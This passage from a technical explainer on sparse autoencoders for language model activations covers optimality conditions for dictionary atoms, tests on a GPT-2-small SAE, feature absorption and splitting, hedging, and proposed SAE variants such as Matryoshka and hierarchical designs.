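The overlap is the sum of the other latents' values, each multiplied by the dot product of its atom with w. In the example, the first latent's overlap is 0.6 × 1.1875, so its value is 2 − 0.6 × 1.1875 − 0.1 = 1.1875. A one-layer encoder can't subtract the overlap, because it computes every latent at once. Orthogonal atoms have no overlap, and Dorrell notes that the encoder can also produce the best codes if no two atoms have a positive dot product. But that condition allows at most twice as many atoms as dimensions, far fewer than most SAEs have.

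### A trade between two latents

The condition on pairs of features comes from adding a small multiple of one latent's activity to another's. Suppose two latents have values z₁ and z₂, and their unit-length atoms w₁ and w₂ are separated by an angle θ. Let μ₂ be the average of z₂ over all inputs. We replace z₁ with z₁ + δz₂ on every input, where δ is a small positive or negative number.

The change can improve the reconstruction because the L1 penalty keeps latent 2's values slightly too low, which leaves some of its contribution in the residual. Wherever latent 2 is active, the residual's component along w₂ is λ. The average of z₂ times the residual therefore has a component of λμ₂ along w₂. It has no component at right angles to w₂, because otherwise rotating the atom slightly would reduce the error. The average is thus exactly λμ₂w₂. Adding δz₂w₁ to the reconstruction lowers the average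 squared error by

2δ × λμ₂(w₁ · w₂) = 2λδμ₂ cos θ

apart from a term in δ², which is negligible for small δ.

The penalty depends on the inputs where latent 1 was off, since its value there is now δz₂. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of latent 2 on those inputs.

- If δ is positive, latent 1's average rises by δμ₂. Its smallest value is now δm, so we can lower the latent by δm on every input and let the decoder bias absorb the shift. The penalty rises by 2λδ(μ₂ − m).
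- If δ is negative, latent 1's average falls by |δ|μ₂, but some of its values may drop below zero. We have to raise it by |δ|M on every input to keep it non-negative. The penalty rises by 2λ|δ|(M − μ₂).

At a local optimum, the reduction in error can't exceed the rise in penalty for either sign of δ. Dividing both inequalities by 2λ|δ|μ₂ gives

m/μ₂ − 1 ≤ −cos θ ≤ M/μ₂ − 1

The normalised value of latent 2 is z₂/μ₂ − 1, which is −1 when the latent is off and 0 when it is at its average. The negative of the cosine must lie within the range of normalised values that latent 2 takes while latent 1 is off. Swapping the latents gives a second condition, and a pair must meet both. The penalty weight λ does not appear in either condition, so it affects the result only through the codes and atoms that training produces.

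A change to one latent can also mix in the activity of several others at once. Allowing for this gives Dorrell's full condition for a latent d, where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the angles between its atom and the other atoms:

(−cos θ₁, −cos θ₂, …) lies in the convex hull of the vectors (z₁/μ₁ − 1, z₂/μ₂ − 1, …) from all inputs where latent d is off

The directions of an SAE's atoms therefore depend on which latents are active together. They result partly from how the loss responds to the data, so we can't attribute them entirely to the network.

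### Latents that are either on or off

The simplest case is a latent that always has the same value when it is active. If it is active on a share p of inputs, its normalised value is 1/p − 1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. Suppose latent 1 is independent of it, so that both values occur while latent 1 is off:

| Share of inputs with latent 2 active | Allowed range for −cos θ | Angles that pass |
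| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −1 to 9 | All |
| 50% | −1 to 1 | All |
| 60% | −1 to 0.67 | Up to 132 degrees |
| 80% | −1 to 0.25 | Up to 104 degrees |

Independent latents that are active on at most half of inputs meet the condition at every angle, because minus a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. This is looser than Gribonval and Schnass's condition, which excluded angles below 26 degrees for coefficients that are non-zero on 10 per cent of signals. When coefficients can be negative, adding a little of one to the other shrinks about as many values as it enlarges, so mixing them adds little to the penalty. When they can't be negative, adding activity always increases the penalty, and subtracting it can force the latent up on every input.

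If latent 2 is active on 60 per cent of inputs, atoms that point in nearly opposite directions fail the condition. Suppose latent 2 has the value 1 when active and cos θ is −0.9. Subtracting a little of latent 2 from latent 1 then reduces the error by 0.54 (in units of 2λ|δ|) and increases the penalty by only 0.4. A latent active this often can't be part of a global optimum anyway, because replacing it with a latent for the concept's absence, with the atom reversed, reduces its activity from 60 to 40 per cent of inputs and changes only the bias in the reconstruction. This replacement is a large change, though, so it doesn't rule out a local optimum.

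A dictionary cannot be optimal if two of its atoms are closely aligned and their latents are never off together. Suppose latent 2 is active on 60 per cent of inputs, with the values 1 and 3 equally common, so its average over all inputs is 1.2. If it is always active while latent 1 is off, its lowest normalised value on those inputs is 1/1.2 − 1 = −0.17. The cosine between the atoms can then be at most 0.17, so they must be at least 80 degrees apart. If they are closer, adding some of latent 2's activity to latent 1 raises latent 1's lowest value above zero. Latent 1 can then be shifted back down, which offsets most of the loss added by this change. Dorrell's intuition is that aligned atoms explain similar data, so merging them reduces the loss if their latents are never off together.

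Correlation alone doesn't make a pair of latents unstable. Suppose two latents are both on for 9 per cent of inputs, each is on alone for 1 per cent, and both are off for the rest. Their correlation is 0.89, but latent 2 is still sometimes on and sometimes off when latent 1 is off. The allowed range is therefore −1 to 9, the same as for independent latents, and every angle meets the condition.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition by training two-atom dictionaries on artificial data from two known sources. Some pairs of sources were independent, some were never off together, and some were correlated but free to vary separately. He also varied the angle between the sources' directions. To measure mixing, he took each latent's partial correlation with each source (its correlation after removing the effect of the other source) and averaged the smaller of the two across latents. This index is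 zero if each latent follows only one source. The sources stayed separate only where the condition held.

### Which groups of features are stable

The important property in these examples is the range of values that one latent takes while another is off. Dorrell calls latents range-independent if turning one off leaves the ranges of the others unchanged. A group of latents passes for every arrangement of atoms if, while any one is off, the others still reach every combination of their extreme values. Each latent's largest value must also be at least twice its average, so that the hull extends far enough.

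Partial dependence between latents narrows the range. For example, if a latent averages 1 and reaches 10 overall, but reaches only 1.5 while latent 1 is off, its normalised value on those inputs is at most 0.5, so atoms more than 120 degrees apart fail. If a latent is active only when a more general one is, its range shrinks to a single point, and the pair can't be stable unless the two atoms are identical.

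*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem with an L2 penalty on activity. The optimal representation keeps variables separate if, for each pair of variables, the data include every combination of their extreme values. The paper extends the result to other penalties and to variables with more than one dimension, such as an angle on a circle. The same property matters under different penalties, which is some reason to think it isn't specific to L1.

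Statistically independent latents with orthogonal atoms meet the condition however often they are active. If latent d being off doesn't change the averages of the other latents, their average normalised value is 0 on inputs where d is off. An average always lies in the convex hull of the values averaged, and the condition for orthogonal atoms is that this hull contains 0.

Mutually exclusive categories are very far from independent, but they can also be stable. Suppose each input belongs to at most one category, such as mammal, fish or bird. Let qⱼ be the share of inputs in category j, and q₀ the share in none of them. If q₀ is above zero, Dorrell shows that one latent per category meets the condition if and only if, for every category k,

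sum over the other categories j of qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1

The proof uses the fact that an input in category j has a normalised value of 1/qⱼ − 1 for that category and −1 for every other. For a weighted average of inputs to have −cos θₖⱼ as its entry for category j, the inputs in that category need a total weight of qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ). Inputs that belong to no category can take any remaining weight, so the average exists exactly when the required weights add up to at most 1.

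With orthogonal atoms, the sum is 1 − q₀ − qₖ, which is always below 1. Other angles can fail. Suppose there are three categories with 30 per cent of inputs each, and the atom of one category makes the same angle with both of the others:

| Angle | Sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 degrees | 0.60 | Passes |
| 120 degrees | 0.90 | Passes |
| 143 degrees | 1.08 | Fails |

Testing latents in pairs can miss an unstable group. Every pair in this example would pass at any angle, since each latent's normalised value reaches 2.33 while another is off. The group fails because one weighted average has to satisfy both pairs at once.

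Every arrangement of atoms passes if q₀ plus the share of the rarest category is at least one half. With five equally common categories, at least 37.5 per cent of inputs must belong to none of them, and this minimum approaches 50 per cent as the number of categories grows. The days of the week easily meet this condition in ordinary text, because most tokens don't name a day. Considered on their own, seven latents for the seven days are therefore stable whatever the angles between their atoms, so finding them in an SAE is little evidence about whether the network arranges the days in a circle.

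If every input belongs to some category (q₀ = 0), the categories are unstable whenever their atoms are orthogonal or positively aligned. One latent is then redundant, because the decoder bias can represent one category and the remaining latents can represent how the others differ from it.

Dorrell also gives a criterion for concepts that can occur together. It requires an input where each concept is active alone and an input where none is. With orthogonal atoms, the latents are stable if, for every k,

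sum over the other latents j of (average value of latent j) / (its value when active alone) ≤ 1

If a latent's value when it is active alone is typical of its active values, each term is the share of inputs on which that latent is active. The sum is then the average number of other latents active. The criterion covers data with about one active concept per input, which is much sparser than the codes SAEs usually produce for language models. Inputs that activate several latents can only enlarge the hull, so denser data may still pass, but this criterion doesn't guarantee it.

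### A test on GPT-2-small

Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE for GPT-2-small. The SAE has 24,576 latents, reads the activations at layer 8, and was trained on OpenWebText. It suits the test because it has an L1 penalty and unit-length atoms, as in the theory. However, the theory doesn't guarantee that the SAE will meet the condition, because a one-layer encoder can't make every change to the codes that the condition covers.

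There is good evidence that the SAE is close to an optimum in at least one respect. At an optimum, the residual's component along an active latent's atom equals λ. In the units of the loss above, the λ used in training was about 2.32 for a typical input. The measured component had a median of 2.38, and for 90 per cent of latents it was between 2.07 and 2.70.

To test the feature condition, Dorrell uses a number called the hull gauge. Let u be a latent's value divided by its average, which is its normalised value plus 1. For a latent d and a chosen set of others, the gauge is the smallest total weight on inputs with d off that makes the weighted sum of u equal to 1 − cos θ for every latent in the set. A linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, can find it exactly. Inputs on which all the latents are off have u = 0 and can take any leftover weight,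 so the condition holds when the gauge is at most 1. For a pair, the formula is

gauge = (1 − cos θ) / (largest u of the other latent while latent d is off)

Two independent on/off latents, each active on 10 per cent of inputs, have a gauge of 0.1 if their atoms are orthogonal and 0.2 if they are opposite. If each latent is active on 60 per cent of inputs, opposite atoms have a gauge of 1.2 and fail the condition. For exclusive categories, the gauge is the same sum as in the criterion above.

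Dorrell tested every ordered pair of latents that were each active on more than 0.5 per cent of 65,024 OpenWebText tokens. None of the roughly 14 million pairs failed. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 per cent gave 77 million pairs, and none of those failed either.

The test is less strict than these numbers make it look. A latent that is active at constant strength on 0.5 per cent of tokens has a normalised value of 199 when it is on. If latent 1 is off on even one of those tokens, the allowed range is −1 to 199 and the pair passes at any angle. For rare latents, the angles therefore hardly matter, and the test mainly checks whether one latent is active only when another is. A single stray activation of the first without the second would let such a pair pass.

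Passing also doesn't show that a dictionary is optimal, because the condition, though necessary, covers only small changes that mix the latents' existing activity. A dictionary can pass and still be improved in other ways, for example by using a latent that never activates.

The test can fail, though. Dorrell gave GPT-2-small the same tokens and applied the layer-8 SAE, without retraining it, to other layers:

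| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Failing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

In every failing pair, one latent was active only when the other was, and every failure appeared in both halves of the tokens. The failures mostly involved a few latents that were active far more often than at layer 8. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 failures involved one latent that responds to tokens near the start of a text. This latent is active on 6 to 38 per cent of tokens in the first 40 positions at layer 8, but it was active on all of them at layer 6. As a result, any other latent that activates only near the start seemed to depend on it at layer 6. At layer 8, one of these other latents was active on 1,369 tokens, and the start-of-text latent was off for 951 of them.

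The number of pairs that fail is a poor measure of how badly an SAE fits its data. At layer 10, only three pairs fail, even though the SAE reconstructs the activations worse than a constant would.

New text had a similar effect. On German and French Wikipedia, the failing pairs included latents that respond to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". Latents for English grammar, including one for "that", "which" and "who", seemed to be active only when the foreign-word latents were. But on OpenWebText, one such grammar latent was active on 2,129 tokens, and the foreign-word latent was off for 2,115 of them. On Python code, a latent for islands and beaches seemed to depend on one for stray spaces. These dependencies differ so much from the latents' usual behaviour that they are weak evidence of how GPT-2-small organises concepts. They suggest, though, that an SAE trained on German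 or Python would have learned a different dictionary.

Dorrell also looked for groups of latents that fail even though their pairs pass. He searched only around the 25 latents whose pairs came closest to failing, testing each with up to 100 others, so he may have missed some groups. He found none on OpenWebText, English Wikipedia or two other large text collections, where the median gauge for groups of 100 was between 0.19 and 0.26. He also found none on German or French, but the medians rose to 0.60 and 0.57. On code, 2 of the 25 latents failed, and on Python alone, 3 failed.

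In the smallest groups that failed on general code, one latent was active on nearly every indentation space, and each of 20 to 25 others was active at a different depth within the run of spaces. Each of the others was also active on a few tokens elsewhere, which was enough for every pair to pass, and no pair had a gauge above 0.14. But those tokens were largely different for each latent, so a single weighted average couldn't cover them all. In one group, the gauge for all the latents together was 1.09.

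## Why general and specific features do not coexist

Dorrell tested the GPT-2-small SAE on the data it was trained on and found no pair of latents in which one was active only when the other was. Human concepts often form such pairs. Every labrador is a dog, and every word that starts with "st" starts with S. If the network represents both concepts in a pair, the SAE must be handling them in some other way. Researchers had already seen trained SAEs do this in two ways, called feature splitting and feature absorption.

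### A latent for S that is off on "short"

In feature splitting, the general feature disappears, as Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature did in their larger SAEs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a milder case in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another to those starting with capital "L". They don't consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter.

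Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature is still there and appears to work. Another SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent does not activate on the token "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear classifier trained on the activations can detect the S. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", activates instead.

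Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" latent had taken over representing the S. Its atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it is about five times as active on this token. The two latents therefore contribute similar amounts of the S direction. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time, the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect vanished once they removed the S direction from its atom, so the answer depended on that component.

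To measure how often this happens, they used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that track the letter. Start with the best one, and add another whenever it raises the F1 score of a small classifier by more than 0.03, so that a split feature counts as a whole.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are off, even though the linear classifier reads the letter correctly.
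3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer about the first letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 (in logits, the model's raw scores) and its atom has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the linear classifier gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own SAEs for two other small language models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs and varied a lot between letters.

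These rates are probably too low. The procedure misses a token if two latents share the absorbed direction, or if the main latent is weakly active instead of off. It also can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect. All the evidence comes from one spelling task, and the rates for other kinds of concept could be quite different.

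Adjusting the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. The letter latents of very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many tokens, while those of denser SAEs missed few tokens but were active on many wrong ones. None performed as well as the linear classifier. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses in which a latent has to catch every case, such as monitoring a model for deceptive behaviour. Researchers won't see the cases a latent misses if they inspect only the inputs that activate it.

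### The saving from a merged atom

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have orthogonal directions of length 1. A dog of another breed has the activation vector (1, 0), and a labrador has (1, 1), because it is a dog and also has whatever is specific to labradors. With one atom for each direction, both latents equal 1 on a labrador, so the L1 penalty is 2.

The SAE can instead point the labrador atom along the sum of the two directions, at (0.71, 0.71). A value of 1.41 on this atom reconstructs the labrador exactly, and the dog latent can stay off. If 15 per cent of inputs are other dogs and 5 per cent are labradors, the averages over all inputs are:

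| Dictionary | L1 on another dog | L1 on a labrador | Average L1 | Average L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate atoms | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Merged labrador atom | 1 | 1.41 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so any sparsity penalty favours the merged atom. A one-layer encoder can also produce the codes for the dictionary with that atom. With the encoder row (1, −1) and no bias, the dog latent's pre-activation is 1 on a dog that is not a labrador and 0 on a labrador.

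Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole family of dictionaries, in which the labrador atom contains a share δ of the dog direction. In their proof, the cost of a labrador falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1. The saving is partly an artefact, because they let the merged atom grow longer, which lowers the value its latent needs. With atoms of length 1, the cost is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

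which is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The saving is smaller but the conclusion survives. The cost still falls at every step, so gradient descent can move from separate atoms to a merged one without crossing a barrier.

The directions don't have to be orthogonal, either. The merged atom needs a value equal to the length of the sum of the two directions, which by the triangle inequality is less than 2 unless the directions are the same.

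An SAE can merge "dog" into its labrador latent without using an extra latent, because labradors are always dogs and the labrador latent has no other use. Demian Till's essay *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"* (2024) argues, as Dorrell summarises it, that an SAE with enough latents should also encode combinations of concepts rather than the concepts themselves. For two independent concepts, such as "red" and "square", a single latent for red squares reduces the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41. But the SAE still needs its latents for red things and for squares, so the combination takes up a third latent that could have represented something else. If each concept is present on 10 per cent of inputs, the third latent helps on only 1 per cent of them. Combinations of independent concepts therefore become worthwhile only when latents are plentiful, whereas absorption can occur in a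 dictionary of any size.

In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four orthogonal concepts in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare concepts could occur only with the common one, the rare concept's atom became the sum of both concepts' directions, and the common concept's latent switched off whenever the rare one was present. The other two concepts were unaffected.

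Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch, so merging a general feature into a more specific latent frees a place for another latent, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

### Why a nested pair can't be optimal

The loss argument compares particular dictionaries, but Dorrell's optimality condition gives the same result without assuming that the data are sums of a dog direction and a labrador direction. The condition requires that, while one latent of a pair is off, the range of the other's normalised values includes minus the cosine between their atoms.

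Before absorption, the dog latent is on for 20 per cent of inputs and the labrador latent for 5 per cent, always together with the dog latent. Afterwards, the former dog latent covers only the 15 per cent that are other dogs, and the atoms are 45 degrees apart:

| Dictionary | Latent that is off | Range of the other latent | Minus the cosine | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested | Dog | −1 only | 0 | Fails |
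| Nested | Labrador | −1 to 4 | 0 | Passes |
| After absorption | Other dog | −1 to 19 | −0.71 | Passes |
| After absorption | Labrador | −1 to 5.67 | −0.71 | Passes |

The nested pair of dog and labrador latents fails because the labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, which leaves −1 as its only value. The pair would pass only if its two atoms were identical, no matter how common labradors are.

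The change that improves a nested pair is the beginning of absorption. Subtract a small multiple δ of the labrador latent's value from the dog latent. The dog latent then falls slightly on labradors and stays the same on everything else, so it never becomes negative. To first order, the loss falls by

2λδμ(1 − cos θ)

where μ is the labrador latent's average value and θ is the angle between the atoms. This is positive at every angle except zero.

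Dorrell points out that splitting and absorption both produce a dictionary of mutually exclusive categories. Splitting gives every dog breed its own latent, while absorption gives some breeds their own latents and leaves a general latent for the remaining dogs. As a dictionary grows, it might give latents to poodles and beagles as well as labradors, until hardly any dogs are left for the general latent. This is a plausible account of what happened with base64, though it doesn't explain which subtypes get latents first.

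The general concept can remain in the dictionary even when it has no latent of its own. If labradors and poodles each have a direction of their own, at right angles to each other and to the dog direction, their merged atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the dog direction. In a real SAE, the atom for "short" likewise contains the S direction. Chanin and colleagues also cite work on meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the atoms of another SAE. One meta-SAE broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

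### Imperfect nesting

A single exception to the nesting can be enough for a pair to pass Dorrell's test, but some absorption can remain. In another of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the rare concept occurred with the common one 95 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent of the time. The common concept's latent had a value of 1.00 when that concept occurred alone, but only 0.67 when both were present. They call this partial absorption.

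Tilting the rare concept's atom slightly towards the common one reduces the L1 penalty on the 95 per cent of the rare concept's inputs where both are present. It adds error on the other 5 per cent, where the atom now contains a direction that the input lacks. For a small tilt, the reduction in L1 grows in proportion to the tilt but the squared error grows with its square, so some tilt always lowers the total loss. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a pair is free of absorption, and the result for GPT-2-small does not rule out partial absorption.

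Variation in strength has a similar effect. When Chanin and colleagues let the common concept vary in strength, its latent had a value of 0.22 when both concepts were present at strength 1, and switched off when the common concept's strength fell to 0.75. A merged atom fixes the ratio between the two concepts, so the general latent supplies the remainder when the common concept's strength exceeds that ratio. Strengths presumably vary in real networks too, so general latents with unexpectedly low values may be as common as ones with gaps.

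### Absorbing latents in Gemma-2-2B

The Gemma-2-2B experiments by Zhang and colleagues seem at first to contradict this account. In existing SAEs, they found that 99.99 per cent of absorbing latents were not nested with their parent, meaning that neither activation region contained the other. About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents didn't start with the parent's letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's concepts instead of a hierarchy.

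The optimality condition predicts that strictly nested latents won't survive training, so the 99.99 per cent figure is not very surprising. An absorbing latent isn't nested in its parent, because it is active on tokens where the parent is off. The labrador latent isn't nested in the "other dog" latent either.

The tokens that don't start with the letter are more informative, because they show that the specific latent was never a pure subtype of the human concept. In one TopK SAE, the parent latent for S represented roughly "S near the start" and did not activate on 682 of the tokens that start with S. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding". The human concepts are perfectly nested, but the latents group tokens differently. This case is closer to the toy experiment with imperfect nesting than to the example of dogs and labradors.

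In other cases, absorption was spread across many latents. Most of these stood for words or stems, often along with their translations, and each took over about 1 per cent of the tokens the parent missed. Together they accounted for 50 to 71 per cent of the missed tokens, and the rest need another explanation. The share of tokens a parent missed therefore correlated only weakly with its absorption rate (0.15), but counting only the missed tokens that another latent had taken over raised the correlation to 0.95. A latent's failure to fire is weak evidence of absorption unless another latent fires in its place.

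TopK also creates gaps because latents compete for k places. In the toy ReLU SAE, the parent's encoder row had a negative component along the child's direction, which switched the parent off. In the TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the parent had still detected the letter on most of the tokens it missed, since its pre-activation was positive, but other latents had higher pre-activations and filled all k places. As the number of active latents increased, the probability that a parent was active, given that its child was, rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The parents also became less specific, and when the most latents were active, they were active on unrelated tokens too.

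Dorrell's condition applies to an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, so it does not cover latents that compete for a limited number of active slots. With k large enough, a TopK SAE gains little by leaving the parent off. The two accounts are therefore compatible on the facts, but they differ on what a researcher could infer from absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest using it to discover hierarchies in the model, and the latent for "st" shows how this could go wrong. It absorbs part of S, but treating it as a subcategory of S would wrongly include "estanding", which starts with E. Overlapping fragments are common in spelling, though, so absorption might be a better guide to hierarchies of meaning.

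### Changing the loss, the encoder or the structure

If the sparsity penalty favours absorption, one remedy is to penalise absorption elsewhere in the loss. *Learning multi-level features with matryoshka sparse autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the input without the rest. Suppose the dog latent is the only one in this first group. With separate atoms, it reconstructs a labrador as (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1. After absorption, the dog latent is off for labradors, and the squared error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every labrador, while it lowers the L1 penalty by only 0.12 if λ is 0.1.

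This works only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the specific one, so it doesn't help when both are in the same group. The extra loss also distorts the dog atom, because the first group reconstructs inputs more accurately when that atom tilts towards the breeds it has to stand in for. If training minimised only the first group's loss, the best dog atom in this example would be tilted about 17 degrees towards the labrador direction. The full loss reduces this tilt, since later latents can supply the labrador direction, but may not remove it entirely.

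Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B. Their rankings on artificial data conflicted, so a loss that discourages absorption doesn't guarantee better atoms overall.

*From flat to hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) proposed matching pursuit SAEs for hierarchical data. These change the encoder so that it picks the latent whose atom best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the next latent to match what remains. This order suits a hierarchy because once the encoder has subtracted the dog direction from a labrador's activation, only the part specific to labradors is left to explain.

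But the encoder does this only if the dictionary has separate atoms. The merged atom (0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 1.41 with the labrador (1, 1), compared with 1 for the dog atom. If the dictionary contains the merged atom, matching pursuit picks it, reconstructs the labrador in one step and leaves the dog latent off. Merged atoms would still help an encoder that stops after a few steps, so changing the encoder doesn't by itself remove the incentive to merge.

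Other proposals, including the 2026 preprints *Tree SAE* and *From atoms to trees*, build the hierarchy into the SAE. In the simplest version, a specific latent can be active only when its parent is. A labrador then activates two latents whatever the atoms are, so absorption no longer reduces L0. Absorption can still reduce an L1 penalty, because the parent could be active with a value of only 0.01 while the merged atom represents both the general and the specific feature. The penalty or the rule would therefore also have to account for the size of the parent's value.

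In any design, keeping general latents active means using more latents to represent the same word. A word with five levels of category above it would need six active latents, where an absorbing SAE needs one. At a fixed L0, that leaves fewer latents for the rest of the input, so the SAE would reconstruct it less accurately unless it were made denser.

In a tree, each concept also has only one parent. The "tw" tokens in Zhang and colleagues' data belonged with both T and W, but a tree can place them under only one. Zhang and colleagues think their results favour SAEs with a lattice or graph structure, in which a latent can have several parents, but they haven't built one.

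## Residuals, opposed pairs and ever wider dictionaries

Splitting and absorption rearrange concepts that have latents, but no SAE has a latent for every concept. An optimal dictionary can leave some of the missing concepts in the residual, but must mix others into the atoms of related concepts.

### What can stay in the residual

Dorrell's condition on pairs of features came from adding a little of one latent's activity to another's, while his residual condition comes from adding a pattern found in the residual. Let u be a principal direction of the residual, one of a set of perpendicular directions along which its components are uncorrelated. Let s be the residual's component along u on each input, and σ² the variance of s. The average of s is zero because the decoder bias absorbs any constant error.

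Now add δs to a latent's value on every input, where δ is a small positive or negative number. If the latent's atom is at an angle θ to u, the average squared error falls by 2δσ² cos θ, apart from a negligible term in δ². The latent's average value hasn't changed yet, because s averages zero. But where the latent was off, its value is now δs. As with pairs of latents, the whole latent then shifts until its lowest value is zero, which changes the L1 penalty. At a local optimum, the gain can't exceed the cost for either sign of δ, so

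(λ/σ²) × min s ≤ −cos θ ≤ (λ/σ²) × max s

where the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which the latent is off. Unlike the condition on features, this one contains λ. A stronger penalty makes extra activity more expensive, so more can stay in the residual.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs, with the atom (1, 0), but none for rain. Rain has the direction (0, 1) and is present on 5 per cent of inputs, whether or not there is a dog. The decoder bias supplies rain's average of 0.05, so s is 0.95 when it rains and −0.05 otherwise, and σ² is 0.0475. If λ is 0.1, −cos θ can be anywhere from −0.11 to 2. Here it is 0, so rain can stay in the residual.

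Now suppose the missing concept is "labrador" and a quarter of the dogs are labradors. If the dog latent has the same value on every dog, the best atom points along (1, 0.25) instead of (1, 0), because the tilt reduces the error on labradors by more than it adds on other dogs. The residual in the labrador direction is then 0.75 on labradors, −0.25 on other dogs and 0 on everything else. Since s is always 0 when the dog latent is off, the condition requires the atom to be at right angles to the labrador direction. The tilted atom is not, so the dictionary fails the condition whatever λ is. The dictionary can improve by raising the dog latent on labradors and lowering it on other dogs. This leaves the L1 penalty unchanged because the latent is already on for all of them. The atom then tilts further, from 14 degrees to about 18 if λ is small.

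Partial nesting restricts the dictionary on only one side. In Dorrell's example, a concept such as "yellow" reaches full strength only in daytime and is weak otherwise. This makes the largest value of s small when the "daytime" latent is off, so the dictionary fails only if the "daytime" atom and the missing direction point away from each other.

Dorrell checked the GPT-2-small SAEs against the 50 largest directions in their residuals. For each dataset he computed the smallest λ at which every latent would pass and divided it by the λ used in training, so a ratio above 1 means that at least one latent fails. On OpenWebText and on English, German and French Wikipedia, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 for SAEs with 768 to 24,576 latents. On code it was between 1.0 and 1.9, with the clearest failures in the smallest SAE. The failing latents aligned with a direction that runs from indentation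 spaces to fragments of variable names. The test isn't very sensitive. The layer-8 SAE leaves 77 per cent of the variance unexplained when applied to layer 4, but it still passes with a ratio of 0.78.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found this kind of mixing in trained SAEs. In their simplest experiment, the data contain two concepts with perpendicular directions, and the SAE has only one latent. The first concept is present on 25 per cent of inputs, and the researchers varied how the second depends on it:

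| Second concept | Frequency with the first | Frequency without it | What the latent learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same, if the L1 penalty was weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

In the nested case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first, which is also the slope of the best-fitting line through these data. A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this mixing, because mixing in a nested concept never activates the latent on additional inputs. Mixing in a positively correlated concept does, so a strong enough penalty prevented it. With two latents, the SAE separated the correlated concepts correctly.

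Hedging therefore has a different cause from absorption. Hedging lowers the reconstruction error when there are too few latents, while absorption lowers the sparsity penalty when there are enough. Hedging also affects the encoder row and the atom in the same way, whereas absorption gives the general latent's encoder row a negative component and leaves its atom unchanged.

To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions on another 250 million. An old atom that contained part of a concept should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. They measured how much of the change in the old atoms lay in the span of the new ones, and subtracted the same figure for 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this score was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than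 for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

Random directions are a lenient baseline because atoms tend to lie where the activations vary most. Even without hedging, a change in an old atom would probably overlap more with the new atoms than with random directions. The fall with width is therefore better evidence than the failure to reach zero. One example also fits the theory. When the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, the new latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

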